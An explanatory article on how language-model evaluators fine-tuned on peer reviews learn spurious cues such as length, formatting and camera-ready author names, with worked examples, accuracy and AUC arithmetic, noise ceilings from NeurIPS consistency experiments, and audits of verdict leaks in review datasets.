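# Spurious cues in language-model evaluators fine-tuned on reviews: how they are learned, why accuracy falls when they disappear, and how to detect them

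## What a fine-tuned evaluator learns from reviews, and what makes a cue spurious

A fine-tuned evaluator is a language model trained further on examples of human judgement to score or rank new work, such as a scientific paper, a chatbot's answer or an AI agent's task log. A prompted evaluator is a general language model that judges by following instructions, without this further training. Many of the well-documented fine-tuned evaluators are trained on peer reviews, because the website OpenReview publishes conference submissions together with their reviews, ratings and decisions. Two machine-learning conferences recur in this literature. One is ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, and the other is NeurIPS, which is short for Neural Information Processing Systems.

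Developers turned to fine-tuning partly because prompted evaluators are too generous. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), lists overly positive, generic feedback among the reasons for the change, along with failure to follow the required review format. In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) ran four prompted models on 400 conference papers. The models' average ratings were between 6.9 and 8.1 on a ten-point scale, while human reviewers averaged 5.4.

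Training on human verdicts can correct this generosity, but it also teaches the model to use anything else that helps predict verdicts in the training data. For example, accepted papers may be longer than rejected ones, or carry formatting that the publisher added after the decision. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) state in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* that fine-tuned judges often rely too much on such spurious cues. Their paper is a survey summarizing earlier work, so other evidence is needed to establish how often this happens and how much damage it does.

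### How developers build a fine-tuned evaluator

Developers start by collecting items. Each item has a label, which is the human score, preference or accept/reject decision that the evaluator will learn to predict. For papers, developers must also choose a version, because authors revise after review and the camera-ready version (the final version of an accepted paper) carries author names and publication formatting that the reviewers never saw. Idahl and Ahmadi downloaded the earliest version available, since later ones incorporate the reviewers' feedback. They then removed unusually long and short texts and kept only reviews whose writers declared high confidence, which cut 141,000 reviews to about 79,000.

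Next the developers convert each PDF into text with simple markup or into images of the pages. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) does both. Its text version keeps formulas and tables but loses the figures, while the page images keep figures and layout. The choice of format limits which cues the evaluator can learn, since a model that reads only extracted text cannot respond to the look of a page.

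Each converted paper then goes into a prompt, followed by the output that the model should learn to produce. The output may be a full review with ratings, or just the word "Accept" or "Reject". During supervised fine-tuning, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to reduce

loss = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt containing the paper and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the desired output. The loss falls as the desired output becomes more probable. With a full review as the target, the rating is a few tokens among several hundred, and most of the training signal concerns the prose. With a one-word target, it all concerns the verdict. In neither case does the loss depend on why the model favoured the right answer.

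Finally the developers need a number. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, let their model write a review and extract the rating by searching for phrases such as "Overall rating". Konan and colleagues skip the review and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers:

p(accept) = P("Accept") / [P("Accept") + P("Reject")].

If the model gives "Accept" a probability of 0.54 and "Reject" 0.36, the score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. Reasoning before the verdict did not help in their experiments. Models they trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reasoning that ended in the correct decision, reached 55–56% accuracy on ICLR papers, compared with 66–68% for models trained directly on the decision. They suggest that a single noisy accept/reject bit provides too little information for a model to learn long chains of reasoning.

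What an evaluator learns depends as much on the training label as on the training procedure. Rasool and colleagues first fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2-7B on human reviews, then trained it further on later citation counts, rewarding it more the closer its rating came to a paper's rescaled count. They tested it on the 1,000 most-cited of the papers that one venue had rejected and another later published. The rank correlation between rating and citations (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) rose from 0.68 after the first stage to 0.78 after the second. The second stage thus made the model better at predicting citations, which are only a stand-in for scientific value.

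### Four systems trained on peer review

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built CycleReviewer to supply the reward signal for a second model that writes papers. They fine-tuned Mistral-Large-2, a 123-billion-parameter model, using 4,991 ICLR 2024 papers with more than 16,000 reviews, and kept 782 papers for testing. CycleReviewer writes several reviews of each paper, from the harshest simulated reviewer to the most favourable, and averages their scores. Its verdicts matched the conference's decision for 74.2% of test papers, compared with 75.4% for individual human reviewers. The comparison favours the human reviewers, because their scores had contributed to the decisions.

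Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, built DeepReviewer by training the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 on 13,378 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025 (*DeepReview*). Published reviews seldom explain how a reviewer reached a judgement, so they had other language models write the missing steps: a check of novelty against retrieved literature, a synthesis of the reviews and the authors' replies, and a check of each criticism against the paper. DeepReviewer's accuracy was 64.1% on ICLR 2024 papers and 68.8% on those from 2025. Two smaller versions of CycleReviewer, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, reached about 63% and 68% on the same two sets.

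Idahl and Ahmadi trained OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on their 79,000 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews. It is meant to give authors feedback before they submit, and its developers report no accept/reject accuracy. Its rating matched that of at least one human reviewer for 55.5% of the 400 test papers, and it differed from the human average by an average of 0.96 points on the ten-point scale. For GPT-4o, the best of the prompted models, the figures were 23.8% and 2.34 points. This is good evidence that fine-tuning removed the generosity, but weaker evidence that OpenReviewer can tell good papers from bad. The human ratings had a mean of 5.4 and a spread of 1.2, presumably a standard deviation. If they are roughly normally distributed, a program that gave every paper 5.4 would also be off by an average of about 0.96 points.

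PaperScorer (Konan et al., October 2026) is the only one of the four that learns from accept/reject decisions alone. It fine-tunes 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on two collections, each half accepted and half rejected, after removing author names and other formatting that could reveal the decision. One collection holds 24,888 ICLR submissions, and the other holds 83,656 machine-learning papers from the preprint server arXiv. An arXiv paper was presumed rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in that conference's proceedings. On balanced test sets, the version that reads page images scored 68.3% on ICLR papers and 77.5% on arXiv papers. On the same ICLR papers, DeepReviewer scored 64.9%, and the best prompted model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash (since superseded), scored 65.6%.

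### Reading the figures

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label, and it depends heavily on the proportion of accepted and rejected papers in the test set. Only 31.1% of the ICLR 2025 papers in DeepReviewer's test had been accepted, so a program that always answered "Reject" would have scored 68.9%, slightly more than DeepReviewer's 68.8%. DeepReviewer had still learned something, since its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the human ones, but this was not visible in its accuracy on an unbalanced test set. On a balanced set, the always-reject program scores 50%, so comparing an evaluator's accuracy with it is informative.

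Accept recall, the share of accepted papers that the evaluator also accepts, shows whether it errs more towards accepting or rejecting. If an evaluator accepts 69 of 100 accepted papers and 33 of 100 rejected papers, its accept recall is 69%, its reject recall is 67% and its accuracy is 68%. These are roughly PaperScorer's results on ICLR. When Konan and colleagues tested the same model at ICLR's real acceptance rate of about 31%, its accuracy was 65.6%, again lower than the roughly 69% it would get by rejecting every paper. But 47% of the papers it accepted had actually been accepted, about 1.5 times the share expected from a random pick.

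Both measures depend on the threshold, the score above which the evaluator outputs "Accept", but AUC (area under the curve) does not. AUC is the probability that the evaluator scores a random accepted item above a random rejected one. Suppose three accepted papers receive scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and three rejected papers receive 0.45, 0.4 and 0.2. The accepted paper scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. With a threshold of 0.5, the evaluator gets five of the six papers right. With a threshold of 0.7, it gets only four right, because it now rejects the accepted paper that scored 0.6, but the AUC is still 0.78.

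On PaperScorer's ICLR test set, DeepReviewer and a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both had an AUC of 0.667. The agent was less accurate, at 55.3% compared with DeepReviewer's 64.9%, because it accepted only one paper in ten. PaperScorer's AUC was 0.736 on ICLR and 0.843 on arXiv.

No evaluator could reach 100% accuracy, because the acceptance labels are partly random. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge some papers independently, and they disagreed on about 23% of them. To estimate a rough ceiling from this, Konan and colleagues give each paper a probability p of acceptance, so that two committees disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and fit a distribution of p that reproduces both the disagreement and the 26% acceptance rate. Under this fit, even a predictor that knew every p exactly would be right about 80% of the time on a balanced set. The estimate relies on experiments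 at one conference, and Konan and colleagues treat it as a loose reference point, but it suggests that 68% on ICLR is closer to the limit than a comparison with 100% would imply.

### What makes a cue spurious

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to measure. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the evaluator's purpose. Polished page layout, for example, is a legitimate cue for forecasting a committee's decision but a spurious one for judging whether the experiments support the claims.

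It can be hard to tell whether length is a spurious cue. A paper may be long because it reports more experiments, which reviewers rightly value, or because its authors padded it. *Are We There Yet?* (2024), a study of prompted review systems, reports that the systems tended to rate longer papers higher across a set of 1,000, but acknowledges that longer papers may also contain more detail. People who judge reviews face the same ambiguity. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes a bias towards uselessly lengthened reviews and warns that length can be either a superficial signal of quality or a genuine one.

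Exaggerated language is a clearer case, and it is a stylistic cue. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) inserted overblown praise into the key sections of a paper and had a prompted evaluator score it five times with the praise and five times without. The scores were higher with the praise, although the research was the same.

Venue and formatting cues usually come from how the dataset was assembled. Konan and colleagues examined an earlier dataset that used camera-ready versions of accepted papers and anonymous submissions for rejected ones. As a result, author names were visible on every accepted paper but on only 0.6% of rejected ones. A model could learn to label that dataset almost perfectly from whether author names appeared.

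### Presence, use and harm

Papers and their decisions are enough to establish that a cue exists in the data, without involving an evaluator. Konan and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to countable features of papers, and length carried the largest weight on both ICLR and arXiv. A predictor like this that is given only the suspected cue is a cue-only baseline. It measures how well the cue predicts the label, but an evaluator trained on the same papers might still not rely on the cue.

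Showing that an evaluator uses a cue requires a cue intervention, which means changing the cue while keeping the content the same and checking whether the score changes. The exaggeration experiment did this, but only for a single paper and a prompted evaluator. The finding that scores rise with length across 1,000 different papers doesn't show that the evaluator uses length, because the papers also differed in content.

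Relying on a cue is not always harmful. As long as length and quality go together in the papers an evaluator judges, giving length some weight may even make its verdicts more accurate. The harm comes from overreliance, which means giving a cue so much weight that verdicts go wrong when the cue is absent, moved or reversed. This can happen when an author learns that the evaluator prefers longer papers and pads a weak one. It can also happen under distribution shift, when the data an evaluator is used on differ from the data it was trained on.

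PaperScorer gives an example of how large the effect of such a shift can be. Konan and colleagues trained an image-reading model on ICLR papers, and it scored 68.3% on ICLR papers and 64.2% on arXiv papers. A model trained on a similar number of arXiv papers scored 71.5% on the arXiv papers. The ICLR-trained model recognized 69% of the accepted ICLR papers but only 50% of the accepted arXiv papers. Overreliance on a spurious cue would produce a fall like this, but these results don't identify a cue. The arXiv papers also come from other conferences and cover other topics, and their rejections are inferred. Any of these differences could lower the score of an evaluator that used no spurious cue.

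## Why fine-tuning picks up a cue, and what is lost when the cue goes

For an evaluator that answers "Accept" or "Reject", the training loss on one paper is −log P(recorded decision). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gives the recorded decision a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. The average loss therefore falls whenever the model learns to use a feature that separates accepted papers from rejected ones. The better the feature predicts the decision, the more it lowers the loss, whether it is a convincing experiment or a well-spaced page.

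### A worked example

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, and the evaluator can read two yes-or-no signals from each. One reflects quality and agrees with the decision 70% of the time. The other is a spurious cue, such as polished formatting, and agrees 90% of the time. The two are independent given the label, meaning that among papers with the same decision, knowing one signal does not help to guess the other. Of 100 accepted papers, 100 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 have both signals in their favour. The other counts are calculated the same way.

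| Quality signal | Cue | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Present | 63 | 3 | 95% |
| Poor | Present | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| Good | Absent | 7 | 27 | 21% |
| Poor | Absent | 3 | 63 | 5% |

The most accurate rule picks the more common decision in each row. It accepts in the first two rows and rejects in the last two, so it follows the cue and ignores quality. It is right for 63 + 27 + 27 + 63 = 180 of the 200 papers, or 90%.

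A signal that agrees with the label with probability a shifts the log-odds of acceptance up or down by ln(a / (1 − a)). The shift is 0.85 for the quality signal and 2.20 for the cue, so the cue decides the verdict whenever the two conflict. Quality still affects the evaluator's confidence. The lowest possible loss is 0.61 with quality alone, 0.33 with the cue alone and 0.29 with both, so training slightly favors learning quality as well as the cue, even though doing so changes no verdict.

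On new papers, the accuracy of this rule is the rate at which the cue agrees with the label. It stays at 90% if the cue behaves as before, drops to 50% if the cue becomes random, and drops to 10% if the cue is reversed, so that nine in ten rejected papers have it and nine in ten accepted papers lack it. An evaluator that judged by quality alone would score 70% in all three cases. It would score lower than the rule on any test set drawn from the same source as the training data, and higher wherever the cue agreed with the label less than 70% of the time. AUC also falls, but less abruptly, because the scores retain some information about quality. For the evaluator that uses both signals, AUC falls from 0.94 to 0.60 when the cue becomes random, while for quality alone it stays at 0.70.

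The 70% mark also matters in training. A cue that agrees with the decision only 60% of the time moves the log-odds by 0.41, too little to overturn the quality signal's 0.85, so the verdicts follow quality and accuracy stays at 70% whatever happens to the cue later. But the cue still affects the score. A paper with a good quality signal gets 0.78 with the cue and 0.61 without it, which matters if the developer ranks papers or sets the threshold at 0.7. Weak cues can also add up, since two independent cues that each agree with the decision 65% of the time contribute 0.62 each and together outweigh quality.

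An experiment with images comes close to this arithmetic. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a network trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The researchers coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network given the same images in grey scored about 73% on both.

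### Easy features come first

In the worked example the cue prevails because it is the better predictor. A cue can also win against a better predictor, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps, picks up some features faster than others. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this in a toy model. Each example has a core feature of size β_c, which always matches the label, and a spurious feature of size β_s, which matches it with probability α. The spurious feature dominates learning when

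β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The factor 2α − 1 is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, so the left side is the spurious feature's average push towards the correct label. At the first training step, each weight changes in proportion to this average. If α is 0.9, the spurious feature needs to be only just over 1.25 times as large as the core feature for its weight to grow faster at that step, even though the core feature is never wrong. When the researchers trained linear models on synthetic data, the models' behaviour on the exceptions switched where the condition predicts.

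Longer training does not necessarily undo the early preference. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports that, in a similar linear task with a perfect stable feature, models reached a training loss of about one billionth and still relied on the shortcut. They used it for the examples where it worked and overfitted to the rest. The paper attributes this to gradient descent with cross-entropy loss, which is known to move towards the rule that fits all the training data and separates the two classes by the widest margin for a given size of weights. A feature with large values gives a wide margin even with small weights.

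These models are linear, and nobody can read β_s off a language model in the same way. Still, length and layout are visible on every page, whereas the soundness of a proof may depend on a few lines. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) describes the trade-off in terms of data compression. A learner describes its rule once and then, for every example, describes what the rule fails to predict. A complicated rule takes longer to describe, so it shortens the total description only when there are enough examples to make up for its extra length. The theory predicts that neural networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the amount of data grows, and they did so on a partly synthetic benchmark.

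The worked example shows how a cue can delay this move. Without the cue, knowing the quality signal saves 0.119 bits per paper. Once the evaluator uses the cue, knowing the quality signal saves only another 0.044 bits. If a rule for recognizing quality took 1,000 bits to describe (an invented figure), the savings would equal its length after about 8,400 papers without the cue and about 23,000 with it. The cue multiplies the number of papers needed by 2.7, however long the rule is.

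Reward models, which are evaluators fine-tuned on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, provide direct evidence of how fine-tuning picks up a cue. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracked how confidently reward models predicted each training example during training. Their confidence stayed near zero on most examples, which means they learned little from them. The easy examples, which the models predicted confidently and correctly, were mostly ones where a simple length rule gave the right answer. When the models were confident and wrong, they had nearly always followed the length rule. The paper concludes that a small set of easy examples can dominate what a reward model learns, even after developers balance the data for length. The analysis is correlational, because the researchers sorted existing examples and did not edit their length.

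### Too few counterexamples

A model can learn that a cue is unreliable only from examples where following the cue gives the wrong answer. In the worked example these make up 10% of the papers, but real datasets may contain far fewer. In the dataset where author names appeared on every accepted paper and on 0.6% of rejected ones, a sample of 10,000 papers, half of them accepted, would contain about 30 such examples.

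Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how much such examples matter for BERT and RoBERTa, which are small models by current standards. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. In the 393,000 training pairs, sentences that share most of their words usually do follow from each other, so word overlap is a spurious cue. Only 727 pairs were full counterexamples, in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but the second does not follow. The researchers then tested the models on a challenge set built to defeat the cue, with pairs such as "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer".

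BERT scored 84.5% on ordinary test pairs and 62.5% on the challenge set, while the largest RoBERTa model scored 89.1% and 77.1%. A BERT model without pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of general text) scored 49.9% on the challenge set, which is chance. To test whether pre-training helped the models extrapolate or only make better use of the few counterexamples, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the highest overlap. At a removal level of 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models had fallen to near chance on the challenge set. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop.

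The number of counterexamples a model needs also depends on how hard they are. In a second task, recognizing paraphrases, 247 of 364,000 training pairs contradicted the cue, and the best model scored only 42.6% on the matching challenge set. The pairs in this set were longer and more complex than those in the first challenge set. When the researchers trained models directly on nearly 12,000 of them, accuracy rose slowly toward 90%, whereas every model quickly reached 100% when trained on the same number of pairs from the first set. Counterexamples in peer review are presumably hard too, because it takes expertise to tell a plain-looking paper with a strong result from a plain-looking weak one.

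BERT's accuracy on ordinary test pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on the challenge sets kept rising until about the tenth. If the validation data contain the same cue, a developer who stops training when validation accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned much from the counterexamples.

### Noisy decisions weaken the quality signal

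The quality signal in the worked example agrees with the decision only 70% of the time. An evaluator's poor grasp of quality could explain part of the gap, but part of it comes from the decisions themselves. The best evidence is a pair of NeurIPS experiments in which two committees judged the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014. For the 2021 repeat, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports 203 disagreements among 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%.

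The disagreement affects a larger share of accepted papers because there are fewer of them. In 2021 the second committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the first had accepted, and accepted 14.9% of those that the first had rejected. Many of these cases were close calls. Disagreement fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a pair of decisions as consistent if a committee had marked its own decision as one that could go the other way. But if an evaluator is trained only on the accept or reject decisions, its training labels don't show which ones were close.

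ICLR has not run such an experiment, but *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates the noise in its decisions from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025. The method separates differences between papers from differences between reviewers of the same paper, then simulates two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. The true figure may be higher, because the method gave 21.9% for the NeurIPS 2021 setting, where the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision.

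This last number also affects the accuracy ceiling of about 80% that Konan and colleagues fitted to 23% disagreement and 26% acceptance. The 882 papers behind the 23% include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and the committees accepted only 22.7% of the full set. With 22.7% in place of 26%, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 79%. Excluding the withdrawn papers raises disagreement to 26.6% and acceptance to 26.2%, which lowers the ceiling to about 76%. This last ceiling is the better match for PaperScorer, whose datasets also exclude withdrawn papers. All three ceilings assume a particular shape for the distribution of acceptance probabilities, so the experiments can't place the ceiling more precisely than somewhere between 76% and 80%.

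The ceiling applies to evaluators that read only what the committee could read. A cue that enters a paper after the decision, such as an author's name on a camera-ready version, can agree with the label almost perfectly. If it agrees more than about 80% of the time, it predicts the decision better than a perfect judgement of the paper's content could. An accuracy well above 80% on balanced conference data is therefore a reason to look for a leak. PaperScorer's 77.5% on arXiv papers is harder to interpret this way, because many of those rejections are inferred and the NeurIPS experiments provide little evidence of how noisy those inferred labels are.

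Random noise in decisions weakens cues that were present beforehand, but not cues that appear only after the final decision. Suppose that without noise, a quality signal would agree with decisions 85% of the time, length 80% and author names 99%. If chance then reverses a fifth of the decisions, agreement drops to 71% for quality and 68% for length, so quality is still more predictive than length. Author names still agree 99% of the time if they appear only after the final decision.

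Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, give a formula for this second case, in a model with numerical labels. The label equals a core signal plus noise of variance η²_core, and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance η²_spu. Training loss is lowest when the share of weight on the core signal is

η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu).

When the label noise and the noise in the spurious feature have equal variance, the core signal and the spurious feature each get half the weight. If the label noise has four times the variance, the core signal gets only a fifth. Ye and colleagues also point out that Waterbirds, a popular image benchmark for spurious cues, has no label noise and 5% noise in the spurious feature, which favours the core signal. Encouraging results on such benchmarks may not carry over to review decisions, where the noise is in the labels rather than the spurious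 feature.

### What happened when researchers varied the spurious data

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested how much spurious correlations in training data harm fine-tuned language models. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with direct preference optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). DPO uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. KTO needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable.

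The researchers built nine training datasets around three tasks: questions about a document, school mathematics and instructions with constraints. In some datasets the correct answers had an irrelevant feature, such as a date or a particular word, that the incorrect ones lacked. In others the correct answers came from an unnaturally narrow range, for example only numbers from 1 to 5. Each dataset had two versions, one with the spurious pattern in 10% of the examples and one with it in 90%. The researchers trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on each version by each of the three methods, which gave 3 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 162 checkpoints, or saved models. They then measured how often each checkpoint answered correctly on a wider range of questions. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the three models, first with 10% and then with 90% spurious data.

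| Task and spurious pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: particular word in correct answers | 46.6 → 46.9% | 30.5 → 30.7% | 31.1 → 30.6% |
| Documents: date in correct answers | 39.9 → 42.3% | 31.1 → 30.2% | 30.4 → 31.7% |
| Documents: answer always late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0% | 30.5 → 30.1% | 30.2 → 29.0% |
| Documents: correct answer always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8% | 30.9 → 28.4% | 30.7 → 20.0% |
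| Mathematics: particular word in correct answers | 55.1 → 56.7% | 77.5 → 78.1% | 80.2 → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3% | 78.7 → 77.9% | 80.0 → 75.1% |
| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9% | 40.1 → 37.1% | 38.4 → 39.9% |
| Instructions: word limit, with a set final word | 0.0 → 0.0% | 3.9 → 4.2% | 0.1 → 0.2% |
| Instructions: banned word, with a set final word | 0.0 → 0.0% | 11.9 → 13.3% | 0.2 → 0.6% |

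Of the 27 combinations of dataset and method, accuracy fell in 12, rose in 13 and stayed at zero in two. Only four falls exceeded five percentage points, and three of those were under SFT. Shuieh and colleagues write that models "often but not always degrade" with more spurious data. They found that no method was best throughout. SFT did better on documents, while DPO and KTO did better on mathematics. The comparison is confounded because SFT ran for three passes through the data at a higher learning rate, while DPO and KTO ran for one. Accuracy may have changed less under DPO and KTO partly because they changed the models less.

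The largest fall, from 46.5% to 10.8%, came from training data in which nearly every correct answer was "no answer". A model trained on such data learns to decline, which is a different failure from relying on a superficial feature. The irrelevant words and dates, which are the patterns most like length or style in a review dataset, made almost no difference.

That result is less reassuring for evaluators, because the experiment tested only models that produce answers. A model that has learned to add a needless date can still answer the question correctly, but an evaluator that has learned to prefer answers with dates chooses the wrong answer whenever a bad one contains a date and a good one does not.

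Shahhosseini and colleagues' November 2025 survey nevertheless cites this experiment as the evidence for its claim about fine-tuned judges, just before presenting reinforcement learning as a way to more general judgement. The experiment involved no judges, and under SFT accuracy fell on three of the nine datasets, rose on four and stayed at zero on two. The claim may still be true of evaluators, but the evidence must come from models that judge, such as the reward models that learned mainly from length, or fine-tuned evaluators whose accuracy collapses when a cue moves.

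## Checking the training papers for formatting and venue cues that reveal the verdict

The first check needs no model. The developer lists the signals that could reveal a verdict, such as author names or an acknowledgements section, and counts how often each one occurs among accepted papers and among rejected papers. If a share a of the accepted papers and a share r of the rejected papers have the signal, a rule that accepts only papers with the signal has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accept recall and reject recall) of

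(a + 1 − r) / 2.

In one set of ICLR 2024 papers, 22.5% of accepted papers and 1.1% of rejected ones had a GitHub link in the abstract. On a dataset that is half accepted and half rejected, a rule that accepts only papers with a link would be right (0.225 + 0.989) / 2 = 61% of the time. The score is low because most papers have no link, but 22.5 / (22.5 + 1.1) = 95% of the papers that do have one are accepted. Both numbers are worth calculating because a rare cue can reveal the verdict for the few papers that have it.

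### Accepted papers in their final version

The worst leaks usually come from differences in which version of the paper is collected. Authors may revise their anonymous submission during the rebuttal, when they answer the reviews, but they upload a camera-ready version only if the conference accepts the paper. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, reports that for ICLR 2026 the public PDF is the camera-ready version if the paper was accepted and the version the reviewers read if it was rejected. A developer who downloads every PDF therefore gets a different kind of document for each verdict.

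The camera-ready version sometimes includes the verdict. Sundar, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Metag*, compared early and final versions of accepted ICLR 2024 papers. In their example, the first of more than 1,000 differences is an added line reading "PUBLISHED AT ICLR 2024".

Researchers often overlook which version of a paper they are using. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) lists eight studies that use review data, and only one of them, OpenReviewer, specifies the version. *Re2* (2025), which offers a dataset of initial submissions, calls the possible use of revised papers a "fatal problem" in most existing datasets.

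Removing names and headers solves only part of this problem, because authors also fix what the reviewers criticized. Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, gave AI reviewers the camera-ready version of 24 accepted papers and the original submission of 24 rejected ones. The area chairs, who oversee the human reviewers, had treated 170 of those reviewers' concerns as resolved, and the fix was visible in the PDF for 130 of them. An evaluator fine-tuned to reproduce human reviews from such PDFs would learn to criticize faults that are no longer there. An evaluator trained on decisions would learn from revised versions of accepted papers and unrevised versions of many rejected ones.

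Lu measured the effect on scores with papers from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference whose review system keeps both the submitted draft and the camera-ready version. Papers with middling to low initial scores tended to change most in length, and methods and results changed more than introductions and conclusions. Four prompted evaluators scored both versions almost the same until Lu deleted the names and affiliations from the camera-ready papers. The larger model of each family then scored those papers higher than the drafts, by 0.12 and 0.07 points. The names and affiliations had lowered the scores, which hid the effect of the revisions. These effects are small, but none of the four models had trained on labels that rewarded camera-ready papers.

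Scores can also change between versions of a review. In Lu's data, the overall score changed in 29.7% of reviews after the rebuttal, though the review text may stay the same. Lu had the same four models predict the score from the review text. Qwen3.5-27B did best against the initial scores, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did best against the later ones. A developer who pairs early text with late scores could therefore choose the wrong model.

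### PaperScorer's audit

Konan and colleagues counted six signals in two public datasets, in their own ICLR 2024 download before cleaning, and in the years they kept for PaperScorer. One public dataset comes from *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that writes research papers and a test of its automated reviewer on 500 ICLR 2022 papers. Author names appear on every accepted paper in this dataset. The other public dataset is DeepReview. Each cell gives the percentage of accepted papers with the signal, then the percentage of rejected papers.

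| Dataset | LaTeX source in the text | Author names | Affiliation before the abstract | Acknowledgements section | Affiliation in the acknowledgements | GitHub link in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReview 2024 | 78.7 / 41.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.7 / 0.2 | 16.4 / 2.8 | 4.4 / 1.1 | 4.0 / 0.5 |
| DeepReview 2025 | 53.0 / 37.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 4.9 / 2.8 | 1.3 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
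| AI Scientist 2022 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.6 | 53.8 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 2.8 | 48.9 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| ICLR 2024, uncleaned | 0.0 / 0.0 | 99.7 / 0.4 | 51.1 / 0.04 | 73.9 / 1.7 | 31.8 / 0.1 | 22.5 / 1.1 |
| PaperScorer's ICLR years | 0.01 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.92 / 1.73 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

In the AI Scientist data, a rule based on author names predicts the verdict with a balanced accuracy of 99.7%. If a developer deleted the names, a rule that checks for an acknowledgements section would still reach 86%.

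File conversion leaks the verdict in the DeepReview data, even though the data have no visible names. Most machine-learning papers are written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Zhu and colleagues used a paper's LaTeX source when arXiv had it and converted the PDF otherwise, so commands such as \cite remain in only some of the texts. They appear in 78.7% of accepted 2024 papers and 41.2% of rejected ones, probably because accepted papers are more likely to have their source posted. A rule based on these commands has a balanced accuracy of 69%. Weng and colleagues mixed LaTeX files and converted PDFs in the same way for CycleReviewer, so their data may have the same leak, but the audit did not include them.

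For their own ICLR data, Konan and colleagues took the latest version of each paper from before the camera-ready stage and converted every PDF with the same tool. They removed page headers, line numbers, names, affiliations, acknowledgements, code links and everything from the reference list onwards. The largest remaining difference is that 0.92% of accepted papers and 1.73% of rejected ones still have an acknowledgements section. With about 12,400 papers in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap this large, but a rule that used it to predict the verdict would be right only 50.4% of the time. In a large dataset, the accuracy of such a rule is therefore a better guide than a significance test to how much a cue reveals.

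A count like this covers only the listed signals. For example, some ICLR authors mark their rebuttal changes in coloured text, which a model that reads page images can detect. Konan and colleagues mention the colour but do not count it. Accepted papers also still have more text, figures and citations than rejected ones after cleaning, so a separate test should measure how well length and style predict the verdict.

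### Whether a model used the leak

A model trained or tested on a dataset with a leak does not necessarily use the leak. The AI Scientist's reviewer, a prompted GPT-4o model, had a balanced accuracy of only 65% on papers where author names alone would have given 99.7%. It had never been trained on labels that connected names with acceptance. The leak would matter far more to a developer who fine-tuned an evaluator on the same papers.

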